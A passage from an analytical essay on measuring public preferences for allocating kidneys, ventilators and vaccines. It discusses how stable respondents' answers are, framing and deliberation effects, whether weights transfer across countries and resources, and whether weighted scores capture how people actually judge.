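Close decisions are also the ones designers most need to learn from. If everybody prefers a patient who would gain 15 more years of life to one who has waited a month longer, designers learn very little about how many years of life should offset a year of waiting. They can find that trade-off only near the point where respondents switch from one patient to the other, which is where respondents are least likely to repeat their answers.

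### Does the underlying rule change?

Model instability is change over time in the decision rule that best fits one person's answers. To measure it, the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, then checked how often two models of the same person predicted the same choice across all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, the predictions matched 79.6% of the time on average.

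People may have changed their rule for fewer than a fifth of all patients, because a model can't recover a rule exactly from 60 answers. When the researchers put invented answers from a completely fixed rule through the same procedure, the resulting models agreed only 88.6% of the time. If that is a fair benchmark, more than half of the apparent instability came from the method.

Models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time, about six points less than models of the same person fitted to different sessions. The true gap is probably wider, because the comparison between people used models fitted to all of a person's sessions, while the comparison of people with themselves used models fitted to one session each. Models fitted to more answers are less erratic.

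### A larger study

*Moral Change or Noise?* reports a similar experiment with 404 people who gave valid answers in three to five sessions, about two days apart on average. They compared patients on eight attributes, and again saw six comparisons twice in every session. In two of these, seven attributes favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two attributes favoured each patient and the other four were equal. In the last two, four attributes favoured each patient.

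Average response instability ranged from 6% to 20% and was lowest for the two lopsided comparisons. People who considered more attributes changed their answers more often. So did people who took longer to decide, though that link was weaker.

The researchers also corrected their measure of model stability for agreement by chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

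If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Scores fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12.

The researchers then split participants at the median on each kind of stability, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated questions | Fitted rule | People | How their choices developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few attributes, and relied more and more on the most important one |
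| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more attributes, then narrowed in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many attributes, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most attributes, and kept changing their relative weight |

Splitting participants at the median labels about half of them unstable however steady they are, so the group sizes don't show how common serious instability is. The groups are more useful for showing that people change in different ways.

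Instability also made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate neural network on each person's choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. With a single language model trained on everybody's answers, the gap was 5 points, but this model made more errors than the individual models in all four groups. Its gap was probably smaller because it couldn't learn the personal habits that make a stable respondent easy to predict.

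Some of these errors are unavoidable. If a person departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time, a perfect model of their usual answers will still be wrong 20% of the time. Constant random noise would produce a constant error rate, but in the least stable group the error rate rose as people answered more questions after the training questions. This happened with models trained on three of the four sessions tested. Either these people's priorities were shifting or their answers were becoming noisier.

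### Are kidney choices unusually unstable?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save others, then repeated the questions about a week later. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not". On average, 14% of people moved from one side of the scale to the other (8% to 20% depending on the dilemma), and another 11% moved onto or off the neutral midpoint.

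The 14% is not directly comparable with the similar figures from the kidney studies, because Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong counted how often two answers differed, while the kidney researchers counted departures from a person's usual answer. If each answer has a 14% chance of being a departure, two answers will differ about 24% of the time, because either one could be the departure. Allowing for the variation between participants in the second kidney study, the figure for its controversial cases is nearer 20%. Kidney choices therefore seem somewhat less stable than judgements about sacrifice, though kidney respondents had no neutral option and had to choose a patient even when they had no preference.

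People can be even less consistent when judging chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers and judged them again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons.

### What random changes do to a total

Suppose a share p of respondents really prefers patient A, and each answer has a probability f of flipping to the other patient. The share who choose A in the survey will then be:

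observed share = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f

If 60% of respondents prefer A and f is 0.15, then 51% prefer A and say so, and another 6% prefer B but choose A by accident, so the measured share is 57%. A true share of 90% is measured as 78%. Both measured shares are still above half and the larger is still larger, but the 90% majority shrinks by 12 points and the 60% majority by only 3.

This matters when designers turn shares into weights. Suppose that, other things being equal, 60% of people would choose a patient who has waited a year longer, and 90% would choose one who would gain ten more years of life. In a Bradley-Terry model, the weight on each difference is the logarithm of the odds. The year of waiting gets a weight of 0.41 and the ten years of life get 2.20, so the gain in life counts 5.4 times as much. With the observed shares of 57% and 78%, the weights are 0.28 and 1.27, and the gain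 in life counts only 4.5 times as much.

The ratio can also rise. In the kidney studies, people flipped more often on close decisions. If f is 0.15 for the year of waiting but only 0.05 for the ten years of life, the observed shares are 57% and 86%, and the ratio rises to 6.4. Designers therefore can't assume that noise always understates the strongest priorities relative to the others.

Very small flip rates matter most when nearly everyone gives the same answer. In the kidney exchange survey, 14 of 289 people chose the lowest-scoring kind of patient over the highest-scoring. About as many would have done so if everyone had preferred the highest-scoring kind and 5% of answers were mistakes. The strength of preference that designers infer from such a result may therefore depend mainly on how many people misread the question.

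More respondents won't correct any of this. In a survey of 1,000 people with a true share of 60% and f at 0.15, the result will usually be within about three points of 57%. A larger survey will come closer to 57%, not to 60%. But designers who have repeated some questions can estimate f and reverse the calculation:

true share = (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f)

Researchers could also ask every question three times and use each person's majority answer, which would cut a flip rate of 15% to about 6%. But this triples the number of questions, and people drop out. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the larger kidney study, only 132 completed all five sessions.

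In the comparison that A won with 52.9%, the small sample of 52 people is a better reason than response instability to doubt that A was really the favourite. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* suggests that instability makes it hard to be sure. But if both sides were equally likely to flip, correcting for this would make A's majority slightly larger, at about 54%.

### Changes that don't cancel out

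The order is guaranteed to hold only if flips are equally likely in both directions. Suppose 55% of people prefer A after weighing many attributes, and flip 25% of the time. The other 45% prefer B because of one simple rule, and flip 5% of the time. A gets 43.5% of the choices and loses. These numbers are invented, but in the larger kidney study, people who used more attributes did change their answers more often.

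A shared drift can distort the result more than random slips, which partly cancel because some people slip towards A and others towards B. Suppose 60% of respondents start by choosing A, who has waited longer, over B, who would gain more years. Towards the end of a long survey, a fifth of A's supporters stop reading all the attributes and look only at years gained, so A's share falls to 48%. B's supporters have no reason to move the other way, so nothing offsets the change, and surveying more people would not correct it.

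Many people in the larger study came to rely more on their most important attribute. That attribute differed from person to person, so the pooled weights would shift over time only if enough people came to rely more on the same one.

Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that less consistent people can give systematically different answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. In one dataset, people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Those who rated similar requests less consistently gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The scale itself may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, since someone who rates nearly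 everything close to 100 will look consistent whether or not they have thought about it.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or giving less weight to answers that reflect no real preference. They found that one person had rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, and it's hard to see what value those ratings could express. Such a filter would be riskier for judgements about kidney patients. The participants with the least stable answers used the most attributes, so removing them would shift the pooled weights towards those of people who decide by one or two facts. The filter may remove some participants who were careless and others who were trying to take everything into account.

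### Learning or fatigue?

Whether designers should use a person's earlier or later answers depends on why the answers changed. A participant might start by weighing waiting time, dependants and years gained, but by the fifth session choose almost entirely by years gained. She may have worked out what matters most to her, which would make the later answers better, or she may have got tired after seeing about 300 pairs of patients with eight attributes each, which would make the earlier answers better. Her choices would be the same in both cases, so *Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that choices alone can't show which answers to use.

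When a task has correct answers, researchers can check whether people's answers get worse over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records of 2,571 people labelling photographs, and identifies 18 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. Researchers can't measure accuracy this way when people judge which patient should get a kidney, because nobody has an answer key for that question.

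Economists have had the same dispute about discrete choice experiments. Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, found that most respondents in a field study had stable preferences, and that nearly all the others showed both learning and fatigue. If kidney respondents are similar, there may be no single point in the survey when their answers are best.

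Designers cannot always tell carelessness from a real change of priorities by looking at the weights in a Bradley-Terry model. When people only become more careless, all their weights shrink together and the ratios stay the same, whereas a real change of priorities alters the ratios. But the ratios also change when a tired person ignores six of the eight attributes. Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014), in *Learning and fatigue effects revisited*, similarly warn that learning and fatigue can each affect people's apparent preferences.

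Respondents may also grow more consistent without learning what they value. In *Testing preference formation in learning design contingent valuation*, Aravena, Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish values that people discover through repetition from values that are consistent but arbitrary because an earlier price in the survey shaped them. A respondent in a kidney allocation survey could likewise pick up a shortcut in the first session and apply it consistently in the next four.

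When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong put their dilemmas to 241 of the same people a third time, most of the earlier changes in their answers hadn't lasted, and people who had changed once were more likely to change again. About 16% said they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and this group accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. These results count against learning as the main explanation, at least for those dilemmas. But people can be wrong about why they changed their minds, and most had little reason to think about dilemmas involving runaway trains between sessions.

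Repeating a question within a session can help to separate slips from changed priorities. Suppose two answers in the same session differ 18% of the time, which implies that each answer has a 10% chance of being flipped by error. If answers from different sessions differ 26% of the time, the extra 8 points suggest that some people's preferences changed in between. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, develop this kind of model for choices between gambles, combining true preferences that drift with random errors. Inferring a change in preferences depends on assumptions about the errors, such as that people are equally careless in each session. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) points out that every one of its tests for stable preferences also tests assumptions about noise.

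At the end of the larger kidney study, the people with the most stable answers tended to rate more attributes as important than their choices reflected. This fits fatigue slightly better than learning, since someone who had decided that only one or two facts matter would presumably have said so. But the difference between the groups was barely significant, and it didn't appear when the researchers compared people's rankings of the attributes or their written explanations.

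A better survey would bring people back after a rest, repeat some of the early questions, and show them any answers that had changed. Respondents could then say which answer they stand by and why.

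## Whether answers carry over to other questions, places and resources

Even if respondents stand by their answers, each answer is to one question about one scarce resource, from a member of one population, and designers usually want to apply it more widely. A health service might apply weights from a kidney survey to ventilators, or use weights from another country. Even a kidney policy based on a kidney survey depends on answers carrying over, since the real choices won't match the wording of the questions.

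Answers can carry over in several senses. People may still favour the same side of each attribute, such as a long wait over a short one. They may also rank the attributes in the same order of importance, give them the same relative weights, or end up choosing the same patients. Suppose urgency, youth and waiting time get 40, 30 and 10 points in one survey and 50, 20 and 10 in another. The direction and order are the same in both, but the choice of patient can still differ. If one patient's rating is 0.5 higher on urgency and another's is 0.8 higher on youth, the younger patient scores higher under the first survey's weights, by 24 points to 20, and the more urgent patient scores higher under the second's, by 25 to 16. If the younger patient's advantage were only 0.4, the more urgent patient would score higher under both, so the change in weights alters the choice for only some pairs of patients.

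### Rewording the question

Ubel, Baron and Asch (2001), in *Preference for Equity As a Framing Effect*, studied choices between screening tests for people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. In their earlier work, most participants preferred to use a fixed budget to offer all enrollees a less effective test rather than offer half of them a more effective one. Far fewer chose the less effective test when it would also reach only some enrollees. The 2001 studies again found a stronger preference for equality when the wider option covered the whole population than when it covered half.

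Suppose a cheap test offered to everyone would save 1,000 lives, and a better test offered to only some people would save 1,100. Someone who chooses the cheap test gives up 100 lives for wider access, and may think it especially important that nobody is left out. That view is coherent, but it depends on who counts as "everyone". If the scenario adds a neighbouring state where nobody gets either test, the cheap test now reaches only half the population, although nothing has changed for any patient. An organ policy can never reach all the patients who need a transplant, so a weight on equality estimated from a scenario where one option covers everyone would probably be too high for it.

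Grouping the patients can have a similar effect. Rutgers' *Who Gets a Transplant Organ?* describes research by Helen Colby, Jeff DeWitt and Gretchen Chapman in which participants allocated six kidneys among 12 patients. When participants saw the patients as one group, they tended to allocate the kidneys for the greatest total benefit. When the researchers divided the patients into two groups by hospital name, participants split the kidneys more equally between the hospitals and gave up some of the benefit. For example, if a transplant had a 90% chance of success for the six patients at one hospital and 60% for the six at the other, giving all six kidneys to the first hospital would produce 5.4 successes on average, and an equal split would produce 4.5.

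Few people would say a patient should lose a transplant because of a hospital's name, so designers can reasonably discard the effect of grouping. It's less clear how to treat the effect of naming patients. At the height of the covid pandemic, Ritov and Garcia (2022) ran three studies in which people imagined being hospital officials in charge of ventilators. Participants were less willing to take a ventilator from an older patient and give it to a younger one when the patients were named. Ritov and Garcia suggest that anonymity may help officials save more years of life, but names may also remind people what taking away a ventilator means. The anonymous version seems closer to writing a policy, since nobody yet knows who the patients will be, but a doctor carrying out the policy will know who they are.

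The type of question may matter as much as the wording. In the person trade-offs by the Office of Health Economics (OHE), people gave extra weight to severe conditions, while in the choice experiment by Morrell and colleagues they mostly didn't. The two surveys described severity so differently that we can't attribute the conflict to the method alone. There is still reason to expect the methods to produce weights of different sizes, because people state the size directly only in the person trade-off. In a pairwise comparison, they would pick the severely ill patient whether they thought the right weight was 1.1 or 10. To find out how much the method matters, researchers would have to ask the same people both types of question about the same patients.

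The answer options in a person trade-off can restrict the weight it produces. Kolasa and Lewandowski (2015), in *Does it matter whose opinion we seek regarding the allocation of healthcare*, asked people in Poland how many patients with less severe illness would be equivalent to ten in the worst state of health, with options from 10 to 100. Respondents could not give the less ill patients more weight, so every careless answer above 10 looked like support for giving priority to severe illness. They also could not give the sickest patients more than ten times the weight. When the gap in severity was widest, the median answer among students was 100, so a higher maximum might have produced a higher weight.

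### After discussion and reflection

If quick answers depend on wording, designers might hope that people's views would become steadier after some thought. Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson (1999), in *Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting*, tested whether discussion changes people's views. They divided 60 patients from two general practices in York into ten groups, and each group met twice, a fortnight apart. Participants filled in a questionnaire at the start of the first meeting and another at the end of the second. In between, they discussed how to set priorities and worked through hypothetical choices. The moderators made sure everyone could speak but didn't supply extra information.

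The questionnaire listed 21 personal characteristics and asked whether people with each should get higher, lower or the same priority. Between the first and second questionnaires, 105 answers changed from higher or lower priority to the same priority, and 17 changed the other way. At first, about half the participants wanted to give lower priority to smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs, but many of them changed their minds. Fewer people wanted to favour the elderly the second time. The number who gave every characteristic the same priority rose from 6 to 11.

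But on a more general question in the same study, the number of people who wanted lower priority for those largely responsible for their own illness rose from 17 at the start to 21 at the end. Nine people had moved from equal to lower priority and six from lower to equal, so more people changed their minds than the totals suggest. Dolan and colleagues also report that 38% of non-smokers and 13% of smokers wanted lower priority for smokers. Those figures imply roughly a third of the whole group, close to the 35% who finally gave lower priority to people responsible for their illness. Discussion may have made people's views about smokers more consistent with their views about responsibility, without making people more lenient in general.

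The study had no comparison group that answered twice without a discussion, so some answers may have changed because people saw the questions again. People may also have felt awkward about condemning smokers after two meetings with some of them. Still, random changes of mind do not easily explain a shift as lopsided as 105 to 17. Designers who used the later answers would give less weight to personal characteristics, especially lifestyle. They would also have to consider that, after the discussions, fewer participants wanted the public to have more say in setting priorities.

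Another way to reflect is to use Rawls's test and choose without knowing which patient one will be. In two experiments during the pandemic, American participants considered a hospital with one ventilator left. Staff were already preparing a 65-year-old for it when a 25-year-old arrived. Whoever got the ventilator would live to 80. Before judging the case, some participants had to say what they would want for themselves if they had an equal chance of being either patient. This raised the share who thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient from 53% to 66% in the first experiment (414 people) and from 53% to 61% in the second (1,256 people).

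More people failed the comprehension check after the longer exercise, but the second result was nearly the same when the researchers included everyone. A more serious concern is that the exercise may not be neutral. The instructions told participants that they had an even chance of 15 more years under one rule and an even chance of 55 under the other. The averages are 7.5 and 27.5 years, so a self-interested person will usually choose the second rule. The exercise doesn't offer similar help to someone who thinks that arriving first gives a patient a claim to treatment.

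People in York moved towards treating everyone the same after reflecting, while the ventilator exercise moved people towards favouring the young. A designer who wants to base the weights on reflective answers therefore has to specify which kind of reflection to use, and that choice could change the policy.

Deliberation also makes precise weights hard to obtain, because it takes time and the groups are small. Jansen, Baltussen and colleagues (2020), in *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare*, studied a forum in which 24 citizens met over three weekends. Dolan and Shaw, in *A note on a discussion group study of public preferences regarding priorities*, brought 23 people together to discuss donor kidneys over two meetings, as in York. Even in a random sample of 23 people, if 60% favoured a criterion, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points. Groups of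 this size can reveal people's reasons and show whether discussion changes their views, but estimating a weight precisely takes many more participants.

### Asking other people

The best evidence that priorities carry over between countries comes from Duch, Roope and colleagues (2021), in *Citizens from 13 countries share similar preferences for COVID-19 vaccine allocation priorities*. They asked each of 15,536 adults to make eight choices between two candidates for a vaccine. The candidates varied at random in age, income, occupation, risk of dying from covid, and risk of catching and spreading it. Across all countries, being a key worker raised a candidate's chance of selection by about 20 percentage points compared with not working. A high risk of death or of transmission added about 15 points compared with a low risk, and being over 65 added about 10 compared with being 25.

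In all 13 countries, people favoured key workers and those at high risk. The pattern also held for left and right, rich and poor, and young and old respondents. Respondents were recruited online, and those in India and Uganda came mostly from cities, so the samples may have left out people with different priorities. Duch and colleagues reply that the same samples disagreed sharply about other vaccine policies. About 60% in France opposed compulsory vaccination, for example, while few people in China, India or Uganda strongly opposed it. This makes it less likely that the agreement on priorities arose only because the surveys reached similar people everywhere.

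Age was an exception. Chinese respondents preferred candidates of 25 and 40 to those of 65 and 79. Duch and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The more plausible is caution about giving a new vaccine to old people. The other, that the Chinese sample was young, is weak because they had weighted the sample to match the population and respondents' own age made little difference elsewhere. Belgian respondents in another survey showed no preference for people over 60. People in Brazil, Chile, Colombia, India and Uganda tended to favour candidates with low incomes, but this pattern was weaker in richer countries and in China.

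These differences would change some choices but not others. Under the pooled results, a 25-year-old key worker would come ahead of a 65-year-old who isn't working, because the preference for key workers is about twice as large as the preference for older people. The Chinese preference for the young would widen the gap. But if two people differed only in age, the younger would come first under the Chinese results and the older under the pooled results.

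Age groups within a country can also disagree. In the larger ventilator experiment, only 33% of participants aged 60 or over who answered without the exercise thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient. The reported odds imply about 47% for those aged 31 to 59 and 65% for those aged 18 to 30. If 20% of a country's adults were in the youngest group, 50% in the middle and 30% in the oldest, the same rates would give 46% support overall, compared with 53% in the study. After the exercise, the age groups did not differ significantly, though few people aged 60 or over took part in it.

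The Polish study found a large gap too. Kolasa and Lewandowski interviewed 52 people over 65 and 45 students, and classed 19 of the older group and 40 of the students as giving extra weight to severity. The median older respondent treated ten severely ill patients as equivalent to ten others in every scenario, giving them a weight of 1, while the median student's weight rose from 2 to 10 as the gap in severity grew. The older group also preferred adding four years to everyone's life over adding eight years for people with a shorter life expectancy and none for the rest. The median student valued an extra year for the worse-off group about twice as much.

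Kolasa and Lewandowski wondered whether older Poles had kept egalitarian views from the socialist period. The study can't show whether they had, because all the students came from one pharmacy department in Warsaw. The students may have learned to think about severity and benefit in class, and older pharmacists might have answered the same way. The study does show how much a weight can depend on whom researchers recruit. A policy could ignore severity or count a severely ill patient ten times over, depending on which group set the weight.

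In the United States, patients and professionals seem to agree in some surveys but not in others. An OPTN (2022) meeting summary reports that groups generally agreed on how to rank the criteria for kidneys, and the heart survey found the same order in every group. But Messick notes that in the liver survey, patients and carers set different priorities from hospital professionals. The liver survey was large by the OPTN's standards. *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* (OPTN, 2023) reports that it had 1,033 participants, with patients and carers the largest group.

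Something other than the organ may explain the disagreement in the liver survey. Staff explained at a committee meeting that the survey asked about goals instead of specific attributes (summarized in OPTN, 2023). A patient and a surgeon might understand a broad goal differently, while the heart survey's wording, "a pediatric candidate", leaves little room for interpretation. Because the organ, the wording and the participants all changed together, nobody can tell which of them caused the disagreement.

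### Changing the resource

The public seems to favour younger people for some scarce resources and older people for others. In the kidney exchange survey, a majority chose the 30-year-old over the 70-year-old in every pairing. In the ventilator experiments, only a slight majority of those who answered without the exercise accepted giving the last machine to the 25-year-old. For vaccines, respondents in most countries favoured older people. A designer who applied the kidney survey's weight on age to vaccines would therefore prioritise the wrong age group.

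These comparisons are rough because the studies differ in much more than the resource. The kidney patients had joined the waiting list at the same time, while the older ventilator patient had arrived first. One survey asked whom to choose, and the other asked what was acceptable. The OPTN's surveys allow a somewhat better comparison because they covered several organs in one country with similar methods. Weimer (2025), in *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design*, describes five goals behind the proposals for lungs, kidneys, pancreases and livers, including saving the sickest patients first and improving long-term survival.

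Participants weighted the same goals differently for different organs. They ranked nearness last for lungs, kidneys and hearts, but lung participants put being a child ahead of urgency, while heart participants put urgency well ahead of being a child. Survival after transplant counted slightly more than urgency for lungs and only about a sixth as much as urgency for hearts. Some of this gap probably comes from the wording, since the lung survey asked about surviving at least a year and the heart survey about "good post-transplant outcomes". Either way, the OPTN would have made a large mistake if it had used the lung weights for hearts.

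Properly testing whether answers carry over between resources would require asking the same people about more than one. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have done this with matched questions. The OPTN came close unintentionally in early 2022, when it ran its kidney and pancreas surveys during the same weeks. Some people may have answered both, but UNOS (2022) announced a separate report for each organ.

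Researchers could test this without much difficulty by describing the same pairs of patients twice, once as needing a kidney and once as needing a ventilator, and varying which resource came first. They would also need to repeat some kidney questions unchanged, to avoid mistaking ordinary inconsistency for an effect of the resource.

### What designers can reuse

The evidence best supports reusing the direction of a preference, at least for urgency, high medical risk and being a key worker in a pandemic. Even then, designers should check each attribute, as the results on age show. The order of attributes carries over less well. Nearness has stayed at the bottom for three organs, but the order at the top has changed. The evidence gives little support for reusing the size of a weight, which has varied several-fold between organs and between groups of respondents. Researchers have not shown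 that it stays the same when only the resource changes.

Agreement on a preference doesn't settle the decision either, because people who share it can still disagree about whether current policy gives effect to it. Despite similar answers in 13 countries, governments planned quite different vaccine programmes in December 2020. Britain went mainly by age, while an expert committee in France recommended priority for workers who meet the public, such as shop and transport staff. Members of the liver committee also disagreed. According to the OPTN (2023) summary of the discussion, one member wanted children to be a main priority and said that this matched the survey results. Another thought the existing rules already served children well, so the new policy perhaps only had to avoid making things worse. The chair of the paediatric committee pointed out that one in twenty children die on the waiting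 list.

### One attribute, several reasons

Some of this variation is reasonable, because the same attribute can matter for different reasons. Age partly predicts how much a patient will benefit. It also measures how much life someone has already had, and many people think those who have had less should come first.

The same principle can favour the young for kidneys and the old for vaccines. In an invented example, a respondent counts each year of life gained twice as much for a 30-year-old as for a 70-year-old. If a kidney would give the younger person 25 more years and the older person 8, the weighted gains are 50 and 8, so the younger person gets the kidney. Without a vaccine, the younger person has a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying and losing 50 years, and the older person has a 1 in 50 chance of dying and losing 15. The expected gains from vaccination are 0.01 and 0.3 years, so the older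 person gets the vaccine even after the younger person's gain is doubled to 0.02. A survey that recorded only age would produce opposite age weights for the two resources and make the respondent look inconsistent.

Benefit doesn't fully explain the vaccine results. Duch and colleagues told respondents each candidate's risk of death and varied it independently of age. In most countries, people still favoured older candidates when the stated risk was the same. Perhaps they doubted that the three levels of risk captured everything about being 79, or thought old people deserved protection for some other reason. We can't tell which from their choices alone, and the two explanations would lead to different weights for any other resource.

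Other attributes also change meaning from one resource to another. A long wait for a kidney can mean years of dialysis, while a long wait for a ventilator may mean a few hours. Priority for past living donors can encourage people to donate organs, but it doesn't serve that purpose when allocating vaccines. Key workers have a special claim to a vaccine during an outbreak because they can't avoid contact with others, which is a much weaker reason to give them a kidney.

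Designers who want reusable weights should therefore ask directly about the reasons behind people's judgements, for example by showing years gained, years already lived and time spent in poor health as separate attributes. They could then work out how each reason applies to a new resource. Weights on these reasons would probably carry over better than a weight on age or waiting time, but someone would still have to test this by asking the same people about both the original resource and the new one.

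## Whether a weighted score captures how people judge

Even if designers ask about the right reasons, they still have to combine the answers, and a weighted score does this by adding up points. This assumes three things about how people judge patients. First, each attribute counts for the same amount whatever the others are, so an extra year of waiting earns a 70-year-old with no family as many points as a 30-year-old with two children. Second, enough of one attribute can make up for any shortfall in another. Third, any two patients can be compared, because the score nearly always ranks one above the other.

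### How people explain their choices

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. Participants discussed which facts about a patient should matter, then made three choices, each between two patients, and explained their reasoning. Many said that giving each fact a weight came closest to their own method, though they could say only which weights were larger, not how large they were.

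Participants often explained their choices in ways that did not fit a weighted score. Two counted a patient's children only if the children were young, or the patient was young enough to suggest that they were. Another gave waiting time more weight in one comparison than in the one before, because the patients were closer on everything else. A fourth thought that someone with a year to live "has to trump" someone who has waited ten years but needs the kidney less.

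Half of the participants used cut-offs or otherwise didn't count each extra unit equally. Some considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, including one who thought the suffering was enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Four participants counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years, which the interviewers had told them was how long people live on dialysis on average. Four people also changed their minds about whether an attribute mattered while discussing it.

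The interviews may make people's reasoning look more complicated than it usually is. Two of the three comparisons came from the study of repeated kidney choices, where people often changed their answers to those two. Participants decided quickly when everything they cared about favoured the same patient.

Reindersma, van Alphen and Reckers-Droog's *Understanding citizens' preferences for prioritising patients...* (2026) found similar habits in the Netherlands. The study asked 25 adults to think aloud while choosing who should have surgery first among patients with breast cancer, deafness in infancy or arthritis of the knee. Participants thought a wait of several months was worse for an 80-year-old than for someone younger, and worse for someone with a family to care for. They generally accepted a wait of three months, but found waits beyond some point intolerable. A few counted a very long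 wait against a patient, reasoning that someone who had already waited 18 months couldn't be an urgent case.

Participants were told that surgery would not change how long any patient lived, but several didn't believe this about breast cancer. A weight on breast cancer estimated from their choices would therefore include a fear of death that the survey had tried to exclude, however flexible the formula.

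About a third of participants chose the breast cancer patient every time, so the larger survey that followed sometimes paired patients with the same condition to make even people like these weigh other facts. *Societal Preferences For Prioritizing Patients...* (Reckers-Droog, van Alphen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 1,046 respondents tended to favour breast cancer patients, people in worse health before surgery, people who would gain more from it, and people who had waited longer. These average preferences were simple, although the interviews had revealed complicated and sometimes opposite reasons behind them.

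### A rule that no score can reproduce

Designers can fit many of these habits into a score. They can give points for having any dependants at all, or start counting waiting time at year five. They can add a separate item for young patients with children. However, eight attributes make 28 pairs, and each extra item needs enough survey questions to estimate its weight. If a yes-or-no fact should override everything else, they can give it more points than all the other attributes combined.

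A cut-off on the difference between two patients is harder to accommodate. One of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed looked first at years of life gained, and considered dependants only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means a difference of less than five years, and three patients need a kidney:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| H | 10 | 2 |
| J | 13 | 1 |
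| K | 16 | 0 |

J would gain only three years more than H, so H beats J because H has an extra dependant. J beats K for the same reason. But K would gain six years more than H, so K beats H. A score that matched these choices would have to be higher for H than for J, for J than for K, and for K than for H, which is impossible whatever weights or items it uses.

It isn't clear that a policy should reproduce this rule. If all three patients are waiting for one kidney, giving it to any of them goes against one of the three judgements. A linear score that values a dependant at more than three years of life keeps the first two judgements and reverses the third, while one that values a dependant at less than three years keeps only the third. Designers could show people the conflict and ask which judgement they would give up, instead of leaving it to the software.

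### When people would rather not choose

Some people don't want to put either of two patients first. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave two groups the same 15 choices between kidney patients. The first group, of 60 people, had to pick a patient. The second, of 62, could also choose to flip a coin, and did so 30% of the time.

Designers might drop these answers, or count each as half a vote for each patient. Neither method gives the same result as forcing people to choose. For each pair, the researchers identified the patient whom most people favoured:

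| Treatment of coin flips | Share for the favoured patient |
|---|---|
| No coin option | 83% |
| Coin option, flips dropped | 89% |
| Coin option, flips split equally | 77% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, a forced choice would have turned about 71% of the coin flips into choices for the favoured patient. That would mean many people who lean towards one patient still don't think the difference should decide who gets the kidney.

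In one of the researchers' examples, two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when that was an option. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the forced choices would give that one drink far too much weight. This is a good reason to include a coin option in any survey whose results will set weights.

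Designers would still need to know why people chose the coin. In a second experiment, McElfresh and colleagues gave 132 people 40 choices each and tested several explanations on the 106 who used the coin at least once. People might flip when the patients' scores are close, when both scores are high, when both are low, or when each patient is better in some way. The close-scores explanation predicted best for 29 people and the high-scores explanation for 22, while the explanation that each patient is better in some way wasn't the best for anyone. A neural network, which doesn't explain the choices, predicted best for 30.

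If people flip a coin only when the scores are close, a weighted score can match their choices if small gaps count as ties. That doesn't work for someone who flips a coin because both patients have a strong claim. That person might want a lottery between two high-scoring patients even when the gap between them is wide, but not between two low-scoring patients with the same gap.

### Fitting rules closer to human reasoning

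Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to build the habits from the interviews into a model. They assume that people first simplify each fact about a patient, for example by turning the number of dependants into "some" or "none", and then combine the results. In place of a fixed weight, the model learns a curve h for each attribute:

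log [ P(i over j) / P(j over i) ] = h_1(x_i1) − h_1(x_j1) + h_2(x_i2) − h_2(x_j2) + …

If every curve is a straight line, the result is the weighted score. A curve can also jump at a cut-off or flatten out. In a more general version, one attribute can change the curves for the others. For example, years gained might count only for patients without dependants.

The model still adds up the results, so it gives each patient a single score and can't reproduce the cycle between H, J and K. Cousins and colleagues derive this form from a few conditions on choices. One is that a person's chances of choosing A over B and B over C must determine the chance of choosing A over C. They accept that people sometimes break such conditions, and describe the model as closer to how someone would ideally decide.

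They tested it on 15 people from the first study of repeated kidney choices and 40 from the second. They also simulated five decision-makers with known rules, each making 1,000 choices. They fitted each model to one person at a time, using 70% of that person's answers, and tested it on the rest. The table shows some of the average accuracies.

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
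|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| New model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

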